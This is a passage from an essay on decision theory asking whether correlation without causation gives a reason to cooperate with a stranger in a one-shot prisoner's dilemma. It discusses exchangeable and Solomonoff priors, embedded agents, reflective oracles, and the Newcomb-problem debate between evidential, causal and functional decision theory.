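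Vanberg's simple model in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect* shows how demanding this is. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and in each state a fraction p of people lean towards that state's typical act. Two people then act alike with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, this probability is 0.68 and g is 0.36. For g to exceed one half, p must be more than about 0.85, so the player would have to be sure that people either overwhelmingly cooperate or overwhelmingly defect, with no idea which.

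The Stanford estimates differ by 33 percentage points, almost exactly the g of one third that a uniform prior gives. In a questionnaire about the same experiment, Krueger and Clement found a gap of about 20 points between the estimates of students who said they would wear the sign and those who said they wouldn't. Both gaps compare different people and concern a sign rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so they are at best a rough guide to any one person's g. Still, both are well below one half, even though Krueger and Clement found in another experiment that people project their own answers onto others more than the facts warrant.

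A few economists have applied this kind of reasoning directly to cooperation. *A Bayesian model of quasi-magical thinking can explain observed cooperation* (Masel, 2007) does so for the public good game, in which several players decide how much to pay into a common fund. Quasi-magical thinkers act as if their choices affected other people's, without really believing it. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) instead treats such thinking as a bias, and finds in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma that it promotes cooperation less than misperceiving the payoffs does.

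The two kinds of likeness can also add up. Suppose there is a probability α that the stranger runs her procedure, and otherwise she treats him as another draw from the urn with a uniform prior. Then g is α + (1 − α)/3, and she should cooperate if α is more than one quarter. But she needs separate grounds for each kind of likeness. If she is unsure how many people cooperate only because she is unsure how many reason as she does, adding the two counts the same likeness twice.

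### What changes when cooperation gives more

Suppose a cooperator still gives up 1, but the other player now receives 4 instead of 2. Each player then gets 4 if both cooperate and still gets 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The threshold falls from one half to one quarter.

| Prior | r | s | g | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
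| Independent, uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | defect | defect |
| Runs her procedure with probability 0.2, otherwise cooperates 30% of the time | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.20 | defect | defect |
| Exchangeable, uniform | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | defect | cooperate |
| Two possible states, p = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | defect | cooperate |
| Exchangeable, Jeffreys | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | indifferent | cooperate |

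With the uniform exchangeable prior, cooperating is now worth 2.67 and defecting 2.33, although neither the stranger nor the player's beliefs have changed. If g is positive at all, a large enough benefit justifies cooperating, so even for someone who accepts EDT and has settled on a prior, whether to cooperate with a stranger depends on the payoffs. If g is 0.02, the player would have to gain more than fifty times as much from the stranger's cooperation as she gives up by cooperating herself.

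Hofstadter's payoffs fall between these two cases. The Jeffreys prior favours cooperating, by 2.25 to 2, while the uniform prior still favours defecting.

### What exchangeability assumes

The first and third rows of the table assume the same beliefs about the stranger. His chance of cooperating could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The rows differ only in whether the player counts herself as a draw from the same population. If she does, her prior is exchangeable, meaning that it stays the same if the players swap places. Knowing nothing about him gives her no reason to adopt one prior over the other.

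Ignorance alone does not determine which exchangeable prior a player should hold. She could give every possibility equal probability, but the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she gives each of the four outcomes in the payoff table a probability of one quarter, g is zero. If she instead gives equal probability to there being no cooperators, one cooperator or two, g is one third. Both priors treat the players alike and have some claim to be neutral.

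With only two players, exchangeability does not guarantee that g is positive. A player who is certain that exactly one of them will cooperate, but has no idea which, has an exchangeable prior and a g of −1. g cannot be negative if the two belong to an unlimited population whose members are all exchangeable. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, such a prior must amount to uncertainty about a common rate of cooperation, as in the urn. Even then, g is zero if she knows the rate, and it shrinks as she learns how other people have played.

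The argument therefore depends on the assumption that she and the stranger belong to the same group. *Evidential Equilibria* defines an ingroup member as someone about whom a player's expectations change with her own choice, and an outgroup member as someone about whom they don't. These terms name the two attitudes, but she still has to decide which is appropriate.

### Which strangers are like her?

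Vanberg argues that a player's own sense of what to do in a strange game is some evidence of what others will think they should do, because people share tastes and ideas about what is fair or appropriate with other members of their species and culture. Similarly, someone who tries an unfamiliar food and likes it has some evidence that others will like it too. People with unusual tastes might learn not to generalise from themselves in situations they have met repeatedly, but Vanberg argues that in a new situation even they can reasonably begin by assuming that their reaction is the usual one.

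This seems fair for someone who has never seen a payoff table, but less convincing for someone who has read about the dilemma for years and knows her views on it are unusual.

The survey evidence is also mixed. Dawes describes a study in which students in Oregon guessed how most students at Berkeley had answered a personality questionnaire. They were quite accurate when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, but not at all accurate when they guessed that it did not. Dawes also cites a study by Hoch in which business students predicted the answers of ordinary consumers. The students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers', so generalising from herself would have misled a student.

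People seem to draw some distinctions of this kind without being told to. Krueger and Clement report earlier work in which people overestimated how many others shared their answers when they judged the general population or their own sex, but not when they judged an outgroup. *Evidential Equilibria* mentions studies in which people who see themselves as competing with others expect their competitors to choose the opposite of what they choose themselves. A player who thought this way about a stranger would have a negative g, and even less reason to cooperate than if the two players' choices were unrelated.

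The player belongs to many groups. She is a human being, perhaps an economist, and perhaps someone who has just worked out the value of g in a prisoner's dilemma. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference-class problem. It matters here because each choice gives a different correlation. Suppose the stranger has probability w of belonging to the group she has in mind, the correlation within that group is h, and his choice is uncorrelated with hers if he is outside it. Then g is w times h.

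A narrow group makes h large and w small. Among people who have followed the argument for cooperating and accepted it, h might be 0.9, but if only one stranger in twenty is such a person, g is 0.045. A broad group does the reverse. If the group is every adult in her country, w is 1. But she probably has some idea how such people behave, and if her beliefs about them resemble a Beta distribution with u = 3 and v = 7, g is only 1/11, or about 0.09. For g to reach one half, a stranger must very probably belong to the group and its members must behave very much alike, but she must know so little about them that she cannot say whether they cooperate or defect.

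She can avoid picking a single group by spreading her prior over all the procedures that she and the stranger might be using. That prior then determines how much they are likely to share. She needs a way to weight the procedures, such as a Solomonoff prior, which favours those that short programs can produce.

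## Does preferring simple hypotheses supply the correlation?

A hypothesis written as a computer program has a length in bits. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. This expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, in numbers. Every hypothesis that a computer could simulate gets some weight, and the weights add up to at most 1.

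A prior that gives more weight to simple hypotheses seems to favour the idea that a stranger reasons as the player does, because two identical agents can be described with one program and an instruction to run it again, while two different agents require two programs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of rational agents partly on this idea and argue that such agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right about strangers who meet once, the correlation would follow from a general principle of reasoning rather than from a guess about how people think.

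### Agents that predict their own acts

A standard Bayesian agent has a prior over environments, which are rules for what it will observe after each act. It learns from its observations but treats its own acts as inputs from outside the world it is modelling. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent decoupled. Their alternative, the embedded agent, has a prior over universes, which are rules that generate both its acts and its observations. It is therefore unsure what it will do, and when it acts, it learns something about which universe it is in.

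Suppose the agent in a prisoner's dilemma considers four universes. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the one where both players cooperate, 0.4 to the one where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two where only one cooperates. If it cooperates, it can rule out the two universes in which it defects, which leaves an 80% chance that the other player cooperates. If it defects, that chance is 20%. The correlation g is therefore 0.6, although neither player affects the other in any of the four universes.

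The agent then follows EDT, which Meulemans and colleagues choose partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They therefore start from the premise that a correlation without causation is a reason to act.

As with the symmetry argument, EDT gives no answer if the agent is sure it won't take one of the acts. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the prior gives every possible history a positive probability. Most broad priors meet this condition, since it is enough to include one universe in which everything happens at random.

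An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action after any sequence of observations. If the agent's prior treats this policy as independent of the rest of the universe, the agent learns nothing about anyone else from its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an agent behaves exactly like a decoupled agent, which would defect against a stranger whose move it cannot affect. So the agent can cooperate only if its prior links its policy to the stranger's.

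### Hypotheses that contain other reasoners

A player who wonders whether a stranger reasons as she does needs a hypothesis in which the stranger does, and such a hypothesis is harder to construct than it sounds.

A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives some positive weight to the universe the agent is actually in. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that the agent's predictions then converge on the right ones as it observes more. But when two such agents meet, each agent's policy depends on which policies it thinks the other might have. If the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's list, adding it may change what the second agent does. The second agent's new policy may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on.

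The same difficulty affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that plans optimally using a Solomonoff-style prior over environments. No program can compute exactly what AIXI will do, so AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

Reflective oracles can avoid this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even when the program can consult the same oracle. A program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 1 only if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would then be wrong, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. In this case it answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 exactly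 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rule.

Earlier researchers proved that reflective oracles exist and used them to let AIXI-like agents reason about one another. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to embedded agents. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictions. Either lets an agent consider universes in which it and another agent predict each other, without an endless regress.

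Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what can go wrong without such an oracle. Their "joint AIXI" has a single Solomonoff-style prior over both its acts and its observations, so it too treats its acts as evidence. They place it in an environment that repeats each act back to it, which is how a perfect twin's moves would look to a player. They prove that for some sequences of acts the agent never reliably learns this pattern, though a person would notice it immediately.

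This problem is limited, because no program could generate the sequences that cause it, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic environments, and they regard the reflective version of AIXI as a neat solution. Still, a preference for short programs does not automatically enable an agent to recognise a twin, even after many games.

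When a player meets a stranger once, a grain of truth guarantees only that she gives some positive weight to the hypothesis that he reasons as she does. It sets no minimum for that weight, and she has no long history to learn from. The construction also assumes that the players are already alike in some ways. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that all the agents must consult the same oracle, and that those using the reflective universal inductor must also share a prior. Two strangers have no obvious reason to share either.

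### What the theorem about coupling proves

Meulemans and colleagues measure how similar an agent is to its environment, which may contain other agents, by how much shorter the description is when the two are described together instead of separately. Suppose the agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, its environment also takes 1,000, and the universe containing both takes 1,010. Describing them together then saves about 990 bits. (The exact definition uses the prior's probabilities instead of description lengths, and the two calculations agree only roughly.) The average saving, weighted by the probability of each universe, is the mutual information between policy and environment. It measures how much one can expect to learn about either by observing the other, and it is zero only if the two are independent.

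The central theorem is that a policy and its environment are never independent under a Solomonoff prior. This holds for every way of encoding programs and for every universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. For some pairs of policies and environments, the saving from describing them together is as large as one likes. The proof builds both the policy and the environment from one long program, so a program for the universe containing both is hardly longer than a program for either part.

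So the mutual information is always positive, but g can be far below one half or even negative. If the stranger always did the opposite of what she did, their choices would have as much mutual information as those of exact copies, but g would be −1. The mutual information can also be tiny. If each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, a g of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.19 bits of mutual information, and a g of 0.02 to about 0.0003 bits.

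The theorem is also about whole policies, which cover every situation an agent might face, so two programs could share a long routine for recognising faces but have nothing in common when they play a prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a prior can link policies and environments very strongly and still make exactly the same predictions as one without the link.

Large savings for some pairs don't help either. If two agents share a program of a million bits, describing them together saves about a million bits, but their universe still has a weight of only about 2^−1,000,000. A player's choice depends on the total weight of the universes in which the stranger's choice matches hers, which the theorem does not give.

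One can also prefer simple hypotheses without getting any correlation. Wyeth and Hutter describe a prior that weights the agent's policy by its length, weights the environment by its own length, and multiplies the two weights. Each part follows Occam's razor, but under this prior the agent's acts are no evidence about its environment. To get a correlation, one has to apply the razor to the universe as a whole.

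That seems sensible where agents have a common origin, such as relatives or AI systems built on the same base model. Meulemans and colleagues also give a general argument for it. They prove that the linked prior predicts at least as well, on average, as the prior that keeps the same weights for the separate parts but drops the link. However, the average weights each universe by the linked prior itself, so the result should reassure someone who already expects agents to be alike but gives others little reason to change their minds. The linked prior may learn more slowly in universes where the agent and its environment have less in common than the prior suggests.

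### Two identical agents in a repeated game

Meulemans and colleagues apply their theory to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it never cooperates in order to influence later ones. Each round is therefore like a one-shot game, except that the agents remember earlier rounds.

For this example they replace the full Solomonoff prior with a version of the copy mixture described earlier. With probability 1 − α, the other agent is not a copy, and its policy is an independent draw from the same base prior over policies.

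The two agents are in fact identical. They have the same prior and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move, but neither knows this at the start. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the base prior would have made all the moves that each of them has made so far. If the other agent is a copy, only one draw has to fit the history, which happens with probability m. If the agents are independent, two draws have to fit it, which happens with probability m². Given the history, the probability that the other agent is a copy is therefore

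αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

This probability is also the correlation g. Cooperating is better when it is more than one half, which means that

α > m / (1 + m).

Before the first round, there is no history to fit, so m is 1 and the threshold is one half. As the agents keep making the same moves, m falls, which lowers the threshold.

To see how this works, suppose that 10% of the base prior's weight is on policies that defect forever against a defector. Half of the remaining weight is on policies that first cooperate in round one, a quarter on those that first cooperate in round two, and so on. If α is 0.15, the agents behave as follows:

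| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.15 | defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.24 | defect |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.35 | defect |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.45 | defect |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.53 | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate in the fifth round. Only about 3% of the policies in the base prior, by weight, would have switched to cooperation in exactly that round, so when each agent sees the other do so, its probability that it is facing a copy rises to 86%. They cooperate from then on.

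If α were 0.05, the agents would never start cooperating. However long they both defected, m could not fall below 0.1, because 10% of the base prior is on permanent defectors, who would make the same moves as a copy. The probability of a copy would therefore never rise above about 34%. In general, the agents eventually cooperate if α is more than m∞ / (1 + m∞), where m∞ is the base prior's weight on policies that defect forever against a defector. Otherwise they defect in every round. The threshold in this example is about 0.09.

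### Both outcomes are equilibria

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, as Meulemans and colleagues define it, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how the other agents' actions correlate with its own. Those beliefs must also give the right probabilities for what actually happens. In repeated games, embedded agents whose priors have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty eventually get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium.

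Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria under this concept, as they are under Spohn's dependency equilibria, on which it builds. Experience corrects an agent's beliefs about the acts it takes, but not necessarily its beliefs about the acts it avoids. An agent that always defects never sees how the other player moves in a round where it cooperates, so it may go on believing that the other player would defect then. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents also have to learn their payoffs, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some beliefs.

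They also define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, for players who agree on how their choices depend on one another. All the players assign the same probabilities to what the others would do if one player acted differently than she does. Mutual cooperation in a single game is an embedded equilibrium if those probabilities make the two choices match. But the theory assumes these probabilities, and the dispute is about where they would come from when two strangers meet.

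The agents in the table cooperate only because they have watched each other make the same moves four times. Someone who meets a stranger once has not seen any of the stranger's earlier moves, so the repeated game gives her no new reason to cooperate. She would need some other reason to think α is large.

### Is a copy really the simpler hypothesis?

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that Occam's razor provides this reason. They argue that a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This would justify a large α and lead identical agents to cooperate.

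The lengths may well be right, but they compare the copy with only one rival. α is the copy's share of the total weight, so it depends on the copy's weight relative to the combined weight of all the possible different agents.

Suppose every agent is a three-bit program, so there are eight possible agents. A description of a universe with two agents starts with the first agent's program, followed by one bit that is 0 if the second agent has the same program and 1 if it has a different one. After a 1, the description gives the second agent's program. Describing a universe with two identical agents then takes 3 + 1 = 4 bits, and describing one with two different agents takes 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 bits.

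The universe with the copy has a weight of 2^−4, eight times that of any one rival. But eight programs could follow the 1, and together they weigh 8 × 2^−7 = 2^−4, the same as the copy. So α is about one half. (It is exactly 9/16, because one of the eight spells out the first program again.) Longer programs don't change this. If agents are programs of 100 bits, the copy is 2^100 times as probable as any one rival, but it has about 2^100 rivals, so α is still about one half.

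The same holds when programs differ in length. Let "same again" take s bits and "another program" take d bits. Once the first agent is in place, a copy has a weight of 2^−s, and a particular different agent whose program has n bits has a weight of 2^−(d + n). Under a Solomonoff prior, the weights 2^−n of all possible programs add up to at most 1. If they add up to exactly 1, all the rivals together weigh about 2^−d, and so

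α = 1 / (1 + 2^(s − d)).

The length of the agents' programs has dropped out. In the standard table, the player should cooperate only if "same again" takes fewer bits than "another program". (If the programs' weights add up to less than 1, α is somewhat higher, but that sum also depends on the machine.)

With other payoffs, α must exceed the cost-benefit threshold c/b, so the benefit of the stranger's cooperation must be more than 1 + 2^(s − d) times the cost of her own. In the table, as in the mixture, a stranger who isn't a copy is assumed to choose independently of her.

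| Extra bits for "same again" (s − d) | α | Benefit must exceed this many times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.89 | 1.125 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,025 |

If the player treated the stranger's program as an independent draw, the chance that it was identical to hers would be practically zero for any program of realistic length. If she instead prefers simple hypotheses, and a hypothesis can describe the second program with a "same again" instruction, the chance no longer shrinks as agents get more complex. But a difference of a few bits in how universes are encoded can change that chance from 0.89 to 0.001.

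### Near copies and reversed copies

Correlation may also come from programs that share only part of the player's reasoning. Such a program may have a short description too, because the description can reuse the shared part. Meulemans and colleagues extend their theorem to agents and environments built from common components in this way. Suppose α is 1/3 and another third of the weight is on related programs whose choices have a correlation of 0.5 with the player's. If her own chance of cooperating is the same under each hypothesis, g is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in the standard table.

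But the instruction "same again, with the answer reversed" is short too. Suppose a copy has the same weight as all the unrelated programs together, and reversing the answer takes three more bits than copying it. The reversed copy then has one eighth of the copy's weight. This lowers g from 0.5 to about 0.41, so a player who was indifferent should now defect. Probably no person reasons like a mirror image of someone else, but that is something we know about people, and the prior reflects it only if reversal happens to take many extra bits on the chosen machine.

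Meulemans and colleagues also consider a decoupled agent that gives probability α to an environment that simply repeats its move. This agent cooperates at the same threshold as the embedded one, but because it thinks its own move may *cause* the other's. They call this hypothesis ad hoc and think a large α is harder to justify here than for two identical agents. Yet "repeat the last move" is a very short program. A player who knows that she and the stranger choose separately can reject the hypothesis on that ground, but not for being complicated.

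### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it. "Same again" may be built into one machine as a single-bit instruction but take twenty bits on another. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that adopting the Solomonoff prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. Their theorem holds for every such choice because it requires only that the correlation is not zero, but a recommendation to cooperate with a stranger requires a particular amount of correlation.

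When the aim is to predict a long sequence of data, the choice of machine does little harm. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall the standard result that switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. The number of mistakes that a Solomonoff predictor makes on a computable sequence of bits also changes by at most a constant, however long the sequence is. But a player who meets a stranger once has to choose before she sees any of his moves, so she can't learn from her mistakes. For her, a constant of ten bits can change the relative weight of two hypotheses about a thousandfold.

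Leike and Hutter show that for an agent that acts, even a long life may not make up for a bad choice of machine. They construct a "dogmatic" prior for AIXI that puts about half its weight on a world that looks normal while the agent follows some chosen policy but gives it no further reward once it deviates. The agent then follows that policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. This works for any computable policy. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior that makes following it uniquely optimal.

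They also construct an "indifference" prior, under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers all policies equally good, because the machine in effect scrambles the agent's acts with random bits before they reach the environment.

These proofs don't apply directly to the prisoner's dilemma, because they rely on environments in which the agent doesn't know how its acts affect its rewards. A player who knows the payoff table has no reason to fear eternal punishment for cooperating. But one step in Leike and Hutter's argument does carry over. Mixing a universal prior with any single computable hypothesis produces another universal prior, provided the original keeps some of the weight. A player could therefore put 90% of her prior on universes in which the stranger is a copy, making α at least 0.9, or on universes in which he decides by some unrelated rule, making α at most 0.1. She would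 spread the other 10% as before, so either prior would give every computable hypothesis some weight.

A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that such priors are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machine behind the indifference prior unnatural, since it has no short programs. The defender might add that on a natural machine, copying would add little to a program's length. In ordinary programming languages, calling the same function twice takes far less space than writing a second function.

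This is a good reason not to expect "same again" to take hundreds of bits. But in the standard table the player needs to know whether it takes more or fewer bits than "another program", and ordinary languages also make it easy to start a new function. A definition of a natural machine would have to settle the difference to within about a bit, and Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the much broader question of which machine to use. Less precision is needed when the player gains much more from the stranger's cooperation than she loses by cooperating herself. If she gains a thousand times as much, an EDT player should cooperate even if "same again" takes almost ten bits more than "another program".

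## Is a correlation that causes nothing a reason to cooperate?

When a player could gain a thousand times what she gives up by cooperating, almost any positive correlation is large enough. The remaining dispute is over the fifth premise, that the correlation gives her a reason to cooperate even though her choice doesn't affect the stranger's. David Lewis used payoffs of this kind and accepted that similar players' choices are correlated, but he still thought it rational to defect.

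### Two Newcomb problems side by side

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) restates the dilemma as a choice about boxes of money. Each prisoner can defect by taking a thousand dollars from a transparent box, or cooperate by leaving it there. Each also receives a million dollars if and only if the other prisoner leaves their thousand. Two cooperators therefore get a million each, and two defectors get a thousand each.

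Each prisoner faces very nearly Newcomb's problem, since nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. The one difference is that her million depends on what the other prisoner does instead of on a prediction of her own choice.

Lewis argues that this difference is superficial. A prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it, and another person facing the same choice can take the predictor's place even if the two aren't much alike.

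A weak resemblance between the players is enough when c is a thousand and b is a million. In the standard table, the other player's chance of matching her, averaged equally over her two acts, had to exceed 75%. In general it must exceed (1 + c/b)/2, which here is 50.05%, so g need only exceed 0.001. The uniform exchangeable prior, which was too weak for the standard table, gives a g more than three hundred times as large.

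Some philosophers had declined to draw lessons from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an uncanny predictor. Lewis answers that they can't avoid the issue that way, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". Others still question the comparison between the two problems. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the prisoner's dilemma as closer to an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem than to the standard one, and concludes that defecting is correct.

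### The case for defecting

Suppose the stranger has already written down his choice and sealed it in an envelope. A friend who had read it and cared only about the player's winnings would urge her to defect, whatever it said. She knows this without hearing from the friend, so it seems she should defect. The same reasoning applies if the stranger chooses at the same moment, or later without learning her choice, because she still can't affect his. Lewis would defect even if he were certain that both prisoners would choose alike.

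On this view, a cooperator gives up some of her payoff to get good news about the other player. If r is 0.9 and s is 0.1, cooperating leaves her far more confident that the stranger will cooperate than defecting would, but it has no effect on his choice. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a phrase from a later paper by Lewis and say that EDT players "manage the news".

The habit can be expensive. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An EDT player who looked would take both boxes whatever she saw, because that would get her an extra $1,000. But her taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

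An EDT player can reply that the friend's advice rests on information she lacks. Once she knows what the stranger chose, her own choice tells her nothing more about it, and she too would defect. Until then, she denies that the dominance argument applies. Comparing the rows of a payoff table column by column is safe only if the probability of each column stays the same whichever row she picks. For a CDT player, this holds if her act doesn't affect the columns, while an EDT player also requires that her act not be evidence about them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that each theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what the player holds fixed when she imagines acting differently, so dominance can't serve as a neutral test between theories.

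The evidential view is easiest to believe when the other player is an exact copy. Leslie (1991) imagines having a double in another half of the universe who is certain to do whatever he does. Leslie can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone appropriately here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for making sure that things happen. But a player can't make sure of a stranger's choice if it matches hers only 80% of the time.

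### Why the cooperators end up richer

The best-known argument for EDT is based on outcomes. Suppose 200 people play the standard game in pairs, half of them cooperate, and similar players tend to be matched.

| | Met a cooperator | Met a defector | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 cooperators** | 90 people, 2 each | 10 people, 0 each | 1.8 |
| **100 defectors** | 10 people, 3 each | 90 people, 1 each | 1.2 |

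The cooperators did better, and anyone who knew the correlation could have predicted this. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of this argument that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave for Newcomb's problem. They argue that people who take one box foreseeably earn more on average, so CDT commits its followers to an option they can see does worse. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

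Wells objects that if "does better" means having the higher expected return, the argument assumes what it should prove, because expected return is just what EDT maximises. A better version claims that the best explanation of the cooperators' wealth is that they chose rationally. Wells instead attributes their wealth to better opportunities. In one example, someone puts a million dollars in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing for everyone else, and blue-eyed people happen to take one box while green-eyed people take two. The blue-eyed people get rich even though they make the worse choice, leaving a thousand dollars behind every time.

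The table supports the same reading. Against a cooperator, defectors got 3 and cooperators got 2, and against a defector, defectors got 1 and cooperators got 0. Defectors did better in each column, and cooperators had the higher average only because most of them had met other cooperators. CDT players can therefore fully explain the averages. But this doesn't refute EDT, because a player can't choose which column she is in, and her own choice is her best evidence of which one it is.

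In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues against the claim about opportunities. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a man called Jones acts of his own accord while a hidden onlooker, Black, stands ready to step in if Jones is about to do anything else. Many philosophers conclude that Jones had no opportunity to do otherwise.

In Ahmed's version, Jones has two buttons. The first pays $1,000 and the second pays nothing. A chip in his brain detects a signal that must occur before he can decide to press the second button, though it sometimes occurs when he goes on to press the first. If the chip detects the signal, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Pressing the first button always pays $1,000 more than pressing the second would, yet everyone who presses the second gets a million.

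Suppose there was no signal, and Jones presses the first button and gets only $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones can't complain that the million was never available. Nobody was stopping him from pressing the second button, and Black had made it impossible to press it without winning the million. So Jones had an opportunity to win the million and passed it up. Ahmed claims only that this follows if Frankfurt's Jones lacks the opportunity to do otherwise, and a CDT player may deny that he lacks it.

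Even if Ahmed is right, the argument is hard to apply to strangers. It relies on Black's guarantee, but cooperators have no guarantee, and ten of those in the table got 0.

Wells also tries to use the success argument against EDT, with a game in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, or needlessly pay $3,000 for it. A light gives a clue that depends on both the contents and a prediction of what she will do. Wells sets the odds so that an EDT player who looks at the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. She knows this about herself, so she pays a $2,000 fee not to look and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average, while a CDT player looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000.

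Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that the example can be turned into four decision problems, and that EDT players do at least as well as CDT players in each. According to Weatherson, one of Ahmed's objections is that the two players start with different evidence, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the CDT player expects an empty box and the EDT player expects a full one. If this difference makes a comparison unfair, it also undermines the original argument.

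Weatherson adds a game in which a player sees a coin toss and says "up" or "down", and an excellent predictor of her strategy then guesses how the coin fell. An EDT player says different things after heads and tails, which lets the predictor work out the result, and she averages 42. A follower of one version of CDT always says "up" and averages 127. Most of that gap comes from a single prize of 400. If the prize were below 60, the EDT player would average more, even though both players would make the same choices as before. Average success therefore seems a poor defense of EDT, since it can depend on payoffs that don't affect where the theories disagree.

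### Is a stranger more like a lesion or a copy?

Some correlations plainly shouldn't guide action. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. A woman who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking is as strongly correlated with the lesion as these figures suggest, the simple EDT calculation gives refraining an expected value of $990,000 and smoking only $11,000. If she follows it, she gives up something she enjoys without lowering her risk of cancer.

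The arithmetic in the craving example is the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the example, partly because a woman who noticed her own craving would already have the bad news before she chose, a reply known as the tickle defence. They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if either her house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying proves that her house has no termites. An EDT player therefore pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

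With the stranger, much of the correlation that comes from a common upbringing or culture looks like the lesion case. Perhaps generous parents made both players inclined to cooperate. Her cooperating is then evidence that he had such parents too, but how they raised him doesn't depend on her deliberation. If the two players are instead working through the same argument from the same premises, it is harder to imagine her reaching a different conclusion without him reaching it too.

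Yudkowsky once suggested telling such cases apart by asking whether a CDT player would want to bind herself in advance. She would want to commit to taking one box before the predictor examined her, but promising not to smoke would not make her arteries healthier. By this test, a game against a stranger belongs with the smoking case, because the stranger would never hear of her promise. But so does a game against a twin who is already in another room, so anyone who wants to cooperate with the twin and still smoke needs another way to distinguish the two cases.

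### Procedures that are nearly the same

FDT bases this distinction on the function each player computes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it, as their two calculators do. If both calculators are also pink, their colours don't depend on each other, so buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. An FDT player considers only what would change if the output of her function changed. She smokes because that output doesn't affect whether she gets cancer.

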